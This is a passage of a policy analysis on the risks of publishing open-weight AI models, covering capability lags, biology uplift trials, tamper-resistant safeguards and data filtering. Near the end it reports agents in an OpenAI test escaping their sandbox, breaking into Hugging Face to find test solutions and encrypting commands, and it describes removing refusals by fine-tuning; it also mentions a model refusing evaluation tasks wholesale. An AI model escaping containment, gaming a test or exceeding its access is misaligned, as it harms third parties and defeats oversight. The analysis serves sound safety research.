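|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many abilities combined | Best models since January, averaged | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Complete simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
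| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The two CAISI figures come from its comparisons of GLM-5.2 with closed models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability, but to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in computer security. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which names GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on a separate computer security index.

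Epoch's four months and AISI's four to seven measure different things. Epoch's figure averages many abilities and several months of releases, while AISI's describes two models in one field, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. An open model can be close behind in mathematics but far behind in carrying out a long attack. To judge the marginal risk of a release, an analyst therefore needs the lag on the ability that the attack requires.

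AISI had found that open models released from January to September 2025 lagged by six to ten months, so the gap in computer security appeared to be closing by mid-2026. Epoch's later estimate for GLM-5.3 does not continue that trend, but the two organisations use different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap has widened again.

Open models can also stay the same number of months behind closed models while the difference in ability grows. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had measured. The open models in its study matched closed models from before those advances. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for computer security when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models. Kimi K3 came out a month later and did better than GLM-5.2.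 According to The Decoder, it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American evaluation, including on a test that uses 41 real flaws from Chrome.

Marginal risk also depends on price, which the lag does not measure. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network would cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. All 70 might still fail, because DeepSeek tends to stall at the harder steps. But on the narrow tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. These estimates use advertised prices, and actual costs vary with the host.

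### A weaker model that never refused

The lag compares what models can do, but an attacker cares about what a model will do on request. SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, evaluated GLM-5.2 on computer security and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind the leading closed models, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish evaluating it.

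GLM-5.2 could therefore be more useful than Opus 4.7 to someone with bad intentions, even if Opus 4.7 is more capable. Comparing only their capabilities would make the marginal risk look too small. But an attacker might also get the closed model to comply by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. A fair comparison would test what a persistent attacker could get from Opus 4.7, rather than stopping when it refuses.

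SaferAI used the hosted service and did not run the weights itself. Its results describe the model as the host delivered it, without the fine-tuning an attacker could add, so they may understate what the weights make possible. They also show that anyone with access to the service could already get the same answers, so publishing the weights was not necessary for that. Publication added the ability to alter the model, run it unobserved and keep it permanently, which are hard to express as a test score.

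### From test scores to laboratory work

A test can be more realistic in computer security, where the model can carry out the attack itself, than in biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work by hand. OpenAI's biology tests measured how well gpt-oss answered questions, and a model could do well on them without being much help to a beginner in the laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions each in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work,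 and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Five tasks together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus of a kind laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measured a quantity of RNA. The main result was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks, which were keeping the cells alive, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

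| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Slightly fewer people finished in the AI group than in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. The AI group did better at keeping cells alive, where the models could give step-by-step instructions, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Assembling DNA went badly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily recognise the mistakes. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more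 than reading about it.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

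The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also started with a working laboratory and had separate, partly simplified tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the materials and connect all the steps, which would make success rarer in both groups. The trial may also have understated how much the models can help, because a third or more of the participants may have used them poorly. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models, wrappers and users' skills all improve.

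All the models in the trial were closed, but their filters were off, so they resembled open-weight models whose users have removed the safeguards. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had a higher score on Epoch's general index than GPT-5, which was added to the trial partway through. If ability in biology has risen with general ability, the trial gives a rough idea of how much an open model of spring 2026 could help an untrained person. It is a much weaker guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it can't be used to estimate how much a model would help a trained biologist with one difficult step.

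### Measuring a current release

For the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, the question remains open. GLM-5.3 is a good candidate for a proper study, because Z.ai reported large gains in hacking over GLM-5.2, which is available for comparison. A government institute could commission one team to prepare four alternatives, with the same budget in dollars for each:

- ordinary hacking tools and web searches, without AI
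- GLM-5.2, fine-tuned for attacks
- GLM-5.3, fine-tuned in the same way
- a leading closed model with its safeguards on, which the testers may try to get round

Beginners and professional security testers would each use these four options to attack realistic networks with active defenders. The difference in results between GLM-5.3 and the best of the other three would measure what its weights add to an attacker's abilities. The team must fine-tune GLM-5.2, or the study would repeat the weakness of OpenAI's comparison. The team should also include the best open model from a year earlier as a fixed baseline, to show the combined effect of several releases.

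Much of this testing is affordable when the model works alone. At AISI's estimated price for GLM-5.2, 500 long runs on a simulated network would cost about 23,000 dollars. Trials with people are far more expensive. If 6 per cent of beginners succeed without the new model, researchers would need about 360 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each group. A biology trial could use fewer people if it measured progress through intermediate steps with harmless materials, or chose tasks that more beginners can finish.

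Even a perfect trial would measure only the success rate in the formula for expected damage, not how many more people would attempt an attack once the weights were public. To estimate that increase, researchers need records of real attacks. They could use the trial to identify kinds of software flaw that GLM-5.3 can exploit and older open models cannot, then set up decoy computers with these flaws and others and count the attacks on each kind before and after the release. If attacks on the newly exploitable flaws rose much faster than attacks on the others, GLM-5.3 would be a likely cause, although a closed model with the same abilities could produce the same pattern. Investigators who recover an attacker's files could sometimes determine which model the attacker used.

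Researchers studying GLM-5.3 would have to reconstruct the period before August 2026 from existing records. They could set up the decoys in advance for the next strong release, during the hosted stage if there is one.

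## Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

Any realistic test of GLM-5.3 has to assume that attackers will remove its refusals. If some safeguard lasted after release, that assumption would be too pessimistic, and a developer could publish a strong model without making its most dangerous abilities available. Researchers have tried to build lasting safeguards by training models to withstand later changes, making them forget dangerous material, or leaving that material out of training. Leaving it out has worked best so far. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach thoroughly, but only on small models and one kind of knowledge.

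### What a download does to ordinary safeguards

Besides refusal training, filters and monitoring, some developers use watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns that let a detector recognise machine-made text or pictures. People who run a model themselves can remove the filters, monitoring and most watermarks. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, but researchers have repeatedly found that someone with the weights can remove a model's refusals quickly and cheaply.

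Attackers also get past the safeguards of hosted models. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that skilled attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. Unlike the developer of a hosted model, an open-weight developer cannot fix such weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded.

Many people remove the refusals from open-weight models and share the modified copies. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper put the number of models on Hugging Face that users had deliberately fine-tuned to have no safeguards at about 7,000. This is a count of uploads, which doesn't show how many people use them. Many are probably versions of the same few originals, and most models on the site have no downloads. Still, one popular copy is enough for anyone who wants to avoid the refusals. Hosting sites could remove these copies, but Casper and colleagues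 note that the sites struggle to find even the models that break their own rules.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for comparing a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite it as evidence that the gap between the two is wider in larger models. A developer that adds the same refusal training to a larger model may therefore be relying on it to hold back much more dangerous abilities.

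Ordinary safeguards are still worth including in a release, because many people use a model as they find it.

| Safeguard | How long it lasts after a download | Whom it still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Until somebody changes the weights | People who ask for something dangerous by mistake or on impulse |
| Filters | As long as the user keeps them on | Companies that build products for the public |
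| Monitoring | As long as the user's organisation does it | Employers and schools that want to notice misuse of their own systems |
| Watermarks | As long as the user leaves them in place | Researchers who study how machine-made material spreads |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) recommends releasing external safeguards with a model even though users can easily disable them. These safeguards prevent accidents, stop some unskilled people from doing harm, and can be built into other developers' products. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have all published models that screen other models' inputs and outputs.

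A school that runs a homework assistant on an open-weight model can weaken the model's safeguards by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If the school trains the model on its own worksheets, it should repeat the safety tests afterwards. A separate filter is useful because it does not change when the main model is trained.

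Developers can also put a watermark in the weights, where it is harder to leave out than one that a separate program adds to the output. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary modifications by honest users can make current watermarks of this kind undetectable. The UK AI Security Institute compares model-tracing methods to fingerprints, which help the police even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving any.

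### Training a model against its attackers

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR, a method intended to make built-in safeguards survive fine-tuning. TAR simulates attacks during training.

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes the model to undo the safeguard.
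3. The developer measures how much dangerous ability has come back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. In the same adjustment, the developer trains the model on harmless text to preserve its other abilities.

The training repeats the last three steps many times with different attacks. It looks for weights W that make this total as small as possible:

λ₁ · average over attacks a of D(a(W)) + λ₂ · U(W)

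Here a(W) is the weights after attack a, D penalizes dangerous ability that the attack restores, and U penalizes lost usefulness. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. Without U, training could succeed by filling the model with noise, making it resistant to every attack but useless.

The choice of D turned out to matter a great deal. Earlier work had rewarded a model for making the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error shot up during the first few steps of an attack and then fell, so the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding uncertainty, measured as entropy:

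entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, is highest when every token is equally likely. With this penalty, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every stage of its attack.

The team tested dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover weapons-related expert knowledge that is not hazardous in itself. TAR held up far better than 12 other safeguards against up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training. The team concluded that TAR could survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, because anyone who could pay for a large part of the original training could build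 a model without safeguards.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, later tests by Qi's team, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and by a team led by Zora Che found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. It also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Qi's team raised doubts about the tests as well, since the result of an attack can depend heavily on its settings. A safeguard that survives one set of attacks may fail against another, and its designers can easily miss the attack that would break it. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to guard against this by adding new attacks whenever they found one that broke an early version, but they also decided when to stop looking, so they could still have missed some.

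The same gap between designers' results and outsiders' results appears across the field. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues write that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test the same kind of safeguard, the best results are only around several hundred steps. The title of a May 2026 paper is also its conclusion: *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

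Casper and colleagues think developers could improve safeguards somewhat by training against a wider variety of attacks, continuing that training for longer, or starting it during pretraining. But they think some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply enough after pretraining. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive.

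### Making a model forget

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. A model that has truly forgotten how to do something cannot help an attacker even if it is willing to. One leading technique, circuit breaking, changes the model's activations. If h(x) is the list of activations that text x produced before the training and h′(x) is the list afterwards, the training pushes towards two conditions:

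harmless text: h′(x) = h(x)

hazardous text: h′(x) · h(x) = 0

The first condition preserves how the model handles ordinary text. The second makes the new activations for hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the old ones, so later layers can no longer use the information in them.

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to a model with 6.9 billion parameters to compare it with their own method. It worked well at first, making the model do badly on questions related to biological weapons with little loss of general ability. The team then continued training the model on Wikipedia articles, as an honest user might do to adapt it, and the protection quickly failed. Text about unrelated subjects could hardly have taught the model the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

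Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten were enough, and conclude that these methods hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

One likely reason is that training tends to make the smallest change that produces the right output. Blocking access to a fact is easier than erasing it from billions of weights, where it may be mixed up with much harmless knowledge. Further training can then restore access. A 2023 study by Samyak Jain and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and that hidden ones return after a little relevant training.

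### Deep Ignorance

If knowledge is so hard to remove from a model, a developer might do better to keep it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model trained without material on a subject would stay ignorant of it. It focused on knowledge related to biological weapons and again used harmless questions in place of hazardous ones.

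They filtered the training data in two stages.

- A program searched every document for terms on a list. A language model had drawn up the list from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks, which was the case for about 92 per cent of them.
- A small AI classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each one contained the unwanted knowledge or only ordinary biology. The team had trained it on 198,184 labelled examples.

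The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 powerful chips, and the classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to train a model. A developer can also skip the classifier and remove everything the word list catches. This loses more harmless text but is less likely to let something dangerous through.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. They trained another with the strongest filter, which used only the word list and removed about one document in twelve. For a third, they used that same filter for most of the training and both filtering stages in the final phase, when developers train a model on more specialised material. The models had the same design and amount of training, so any large difference between them probably came from the data.

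A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the public biology questions from WMDP, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together.

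On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the first test, though circuit breaking reduced scores there slightly more. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards the team had added after training. Training on Wikipedia did not restore the knowledge either.

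| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Weaker than the unfiltered model | Slightly weaker still |
| Questions without visible options | No better than chance | Slightly better than the filtered models |
| After training on unrelated text | Still ignorant | Protection quickly fails |
| After long training on relevant text | Strong resistance | Much less resistance |
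| With the answer in a supplied text | Usually answers correctly | Resists answering |

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it too expensive and delicate to run. They instead used a similar method that combines circuit breaking with training against simulated attacks on the activations.

Besides keeping the models ignorant, the team tried teaching them falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite the relevant scientific documents with errors, then mixed the altered versions into the final phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

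### Whether 10,000 steps are enough

O'Brien and colleagues do not claim that their models are safe from a determined attacker. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and an attacker who has run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that such attacks may cost only tens of dollars in computing power.

The harder part may be finding material to train the model on. Removing refusals gives an attacker access to knowledge the model already has, but a filtered model must be taught what is missing. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous texts might need rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that data could become the main obstacle, but nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would have to be. Once one well-funded group has collected the data and retrained a model,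 it can also share either with people who could not have produced them.

Filtering training data can conflict with full openness. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, code and filtered training data but withheld the documents their filters removed, since having them in one collection could save an attacker much of the work of gathering them. A developer that wants outsiders to check its filter may have to show these documents to approved auditors instead of the public.

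The experiment was also small by current standards. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested, and leading developers train on trillions of tokens. A filter that misses 1% of hazardous documents leaves 1,000 in a dataset that contains 100,000 of them, and 10,000 in one that contains a million. Larger models may also learn more from each document. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filters. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were not chat assistants, worked only with text, and were tested with multiple-choice questions instead of practical tasks.

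Larger developers have reported mixed results from filtering. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering had reduced harmful capabilities in its own experiments while preserving useful ones. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell why the results differ. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described filtering as one of the most durable defences, but advised developers not to rely on it alone.

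### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Filtering training data works best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts found in a small, recognisable part of the data. Some biological knowledge is like this. A model is unlikely to predict the result of a virology experiment from unrelated text, and a filter can recognise many of the papers that describe it. Most users will never notice that this information is missing.

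Computer security is different because attackers and programmers use much of the same knowledge. Finding a flaw in a program requires knowledge of how it handles memory, passwords and network connections, which ordinary manuals explain. A filter could remove hacking guides, but the model might still work out how to attack systems by combining what it has learned from harmless code. Casper and colleagues point to research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered information, and they list the overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering.

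A stricter filter would also remove the manuals and code, but then the model would be bad at programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues give coding as their example of a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The model would also be unable to help defenders find and repair flaws. Z.ai was surprised by how quickly GLM-5.3 progressed from spotting flaws to planning attacks, which suggests that a developer may not foresee which hacking skills will emerge from training on related work.

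Models can also practise hacking more easily than biology. A model can try an attack on a test system, quickly see whether it worked, and learn from the result without reading a description of the method. A model that only handles text can't get such quick feedback from laboratory experiments. Even a perfectly filtered dataset might therefore do little to limit hacking skill if the developer, or someone else with the weights, later trains the model by trial and error.

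Filtering also does little against simple bad behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models that had seen that text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that insulting someone or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and that a model may need to recognise bad behaviour in order to avoid it. Casper and colleagues report that in sciences such as biology, filtering has been less durable for narrow topics than for whole fields, perhaps because a model can fill a small gap from neighbouring subjects.

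### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model trained on filtered data lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models had little of the knowledge needed to answer without the summaries, but did well when the team placed the relevant summary before the question.

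This matters because wrappers now routinely give models search tools and documents. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist using the supplied text, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can give a model the right document can also read it, so the model adds little. That is persuasive for a question with a one-line answer, but less so for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining a hundred papers. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search the web better than beginners do, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test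 of this in large models.

The provider of a closed model could use this weakness to its advantage by training the model without the hazardous material, keeping that material in a separate database, and connecting the database only for users it trusts. An open-weight developer could publish the same model and keep the database private, but it could not stop anyone from connecting a different one.

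### What developers report

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models.

| Area | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | For which kinds of harm does filtering work? |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 3 | Can a model resist using harmful information that a user supplies? |
| Tests of altered models | 4 | Which changes to a model reveal the worst it can do? |
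| Staged deployment | 3 | Can a developer keep part of a model private without others reconstructing it? |
| Tracing models | 3 | Can a mark in the weights survive ordinary changes? |

Some of the proposed solutions are far from practical. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, but the two parts would have to exchange data for every token, which is slow. It could also publish the model in encrypted form and control what people can feed into it, but existing systems can only handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while leading models have trillions.

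Casper and colleagues also checked what developers say about these techniques. They took the ten most-downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025 and read the documentation for each one's most popular model family from that year.

| Safeguard | Model families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Safety-related selection of training data | 6 of 10 |
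| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of deliberately altered models | 1 of 10 |
| Staged deployment | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing of models | 0 of 10 |

The one exception in the third row was gpt-oss, whose worst-case study OpenAI published separately. The six mentions of training data offer limited reassurance. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences on the subject, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a whole section. Some of the mentions described later safety training instead of the original data, where filtering seems to matter most.

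The survey ended in October 2025, before Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. It measures disclosure rather than practice, since a developer may use a safeguard without writing about it, but users and regulators can't rely on a safeguard they don't know about. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* likewise found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers thoroughly test what their models can do once the safeguards are removed.

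Developers have little commercial reason to change this. A durable safeguard costs money, may make the model slightly worse, and mainly benefits people who are not customers. Casper and colleagues add that some large open-weight developers create legal or technical obstacles for outsiders who want to test their models in good faith.

### A test that would justify relying on a safeguard

Experience with tamper-resistant training shows that a developer's own attacks are not enough to test a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute considers careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights the two most important tools for open-weight models. Such an audit can justify relying on a safeguard only if it compares the protected model with what attackers could use instead.

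Before the test, the developer should publish a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, the claim might be that a skilled team with $100,000 and three months cannot make the new model more useful for a defined set of dangerous tasks than the best open-weight model already available. Several independent teams would then receive the weights, choose their own methods and earn a reward for disproving the claim. They would work on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks and have search tools and documents, as a real attacker would.

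Each team would spend the same budget on three models:

- the new model with its safeguard
- a version of the new model trained without the safeguard, or a smaller pair of models if a second full version costs too much
- the best open-weight model that people can already download

If the protected model ends up no more useful than the third model, attackers gain little from its release, even if the safeguard is imperfect. Comparison with the second model shows whether the safeguard caused this result or the new model was simply weak at these tasks. The auditors should judge the claim by the most successful team, not the average, because one successful team can share its version with everyone.

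They should also be careful about what a run of failures proves. If n teams try and all of them fail, the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. For ten teams this is about 26 per cent, and for thirty it is about 10 per cent. Thousands of people may try to alter a popular model, some of them with better methods than existed at the time of the audit. A developer therefore needs a reason to expect the safeguard to last as well as a record of failed attacks. Filtering can offer one, because an attacker has to replace the missing knowledge and auditors can estimate what that would cost. Refusal training cannot, because the knowledge is still in the weights.

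The audit should also test whether the safeguard survives training by honest users. If a few days of training on hospital letters or school worksheets brings the dangerous ability back, the safeguard has failed without an attack. If a safeguard fails any part of the audit, the developer should make its release decision as though the safeguard did not exist.

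## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

If safeguards do not survive release, both attackers and defenders get the full abilities of an open-weight model. Microsoft and the other signatories of the industry letter expect defenders to benefit. Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more, though each view could be right about a different field.

An attacker needs only one weakness that somebody has left open. Wide access helps defence only if defenders can find a weakness, produce a fix, and get it in place before attackers act.

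| | Computer security | Biology | Synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness | Models can search software for flaws | People's lack of immunity to new viruses is already known | Faces and voices are already public |
| Fix it | Programmers can often write a repair quickly | Vaccines and drugs take months or years | Banks can change their checks, but nobody can undo a published image |
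| Deploy the fix in time | Depends on how soon owners install updates | Requires factories, trials and delivery to millions | Websites often act only after publication |
| Who defends | Every organisation with a computer | Mainly health agencies, laboratories and drug companies | Mainly websites, banks and the police |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities, according to its technical report on the incident. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Agents running on the two models began leaving each other messages in a shared program, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

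The shared program, Artifactory, was supposed to supply the agents with approved software. From 8 July, they exploited an unknown flaw in it to reach the internet, where they looked for the test's solutions and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. On 11 July, one agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own files, including passwords. Agents later ran commands on one of the servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of the company's computers.

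Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company then wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

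Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so none of the stolen credentials in the log had to be sent outside the company. Its investigators could then reconstruct the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. GLM-5.2 also helped them decipher most of the agents' encrypted commands, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

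### What one case can show

*When guardrails go wrong*, a letter in a newsletter that argues for open models, says that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help the defenders, and an open one succeeded. This is accurate, and it proves that a defender can urgently need a capable model that no provider can restrict, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers.

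GLM-5.2's documented role was to analyse the attack. Hugging Face does not credit it with detecting the intrusion or repairing the flaws that the agents used. Many of the other lessons were already known. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating programs that run code, limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials, none of which requires an AI model.

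The obstacle was also a policy that providers can change. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Diana Kelley of Noma Security complained after the attack that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* now describes a "Defense Access" tier that covers incident response and malware analysis. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

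Defenders with verified access still depend on someone else's permission. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that nearly 150 security leaders asked it to reverse the decision. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack begins. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to do this at short notice, but a small hospital probably would not have them.

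The attacking models were closed, but with their safeguards off they behaved much as a strong open-weight model might after somebody removed its refusals. By 25 July, after the attack, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, which no developer could do with a model that thousands of people had downloaded. This control was of limited use during the attack, however. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test.

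### Finding flaws faster than owners can repair them

Defenders have a good chance of meeting the first condition in computer security. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that the best models without safeguards will find a way in if there is one. If so, a defender with the same model can find and fix the flaw before an attacker uses it. This could favour defenders in the long run, although programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

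In the short run, attackers gain more from speed. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the attack failed, but an agent can immediately try again after a failure. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI is shortening the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it.

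JFrog, which makes Artifactory, repaired it quickly. By 28 July, 20 days after the agents first got out, JFrog had published a new version whose release notes credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws. But every organisation that runs its own copy must still install it. Even OpenAI could fall behind on updates. On 19 July, its agents took over one of the company's machines by adapting a published attack on a publicly known Linux flaw.

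A simple example shows how the delay matters. Suppose a new closed model can find a kind of flaw common in hospital software, and hospitals get access to it on the day of its release. They need nine months to repair all of their systems. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in computer security. Criminals can therefore download a model with the same ability before the hospitals have finished:

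exposure = repair time − capability lag

The last hospitals to make the repair are exposed for between 9 − 7 = 2 and 9 − 4 = 5 months.

If hospitals finish their repairs at a steady rate over R months and the open model arrives after a lag of L months, a share (R − L)/R are still vulnerable when it arrives. These hospitals stay vulnerable for another (R − L)/2 months on average, so the average exposure across all hospitals is (R − L)²/(2R) months.

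| Situation | Longest exposure | Average per hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs take nine months | 2–5 months | 0.2–1.4 months |
| Repairs take nine months, but the open developer waits two months longer | 0–3 months | 0–0.5 months |
| Repairs take six months | 0–2 months | 0–0.3 months |
| Repairs take nine months, and hospitals can start only when the open model arrives | 9 months | 4.5 months |

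The last row is a problem for the claim that wide access helps defenders. A hospital that first gets a capable model through an open release gets it on the same day as criminals do. The hospital benefits far more from early access to a closed model and help with repairs than from a public download.

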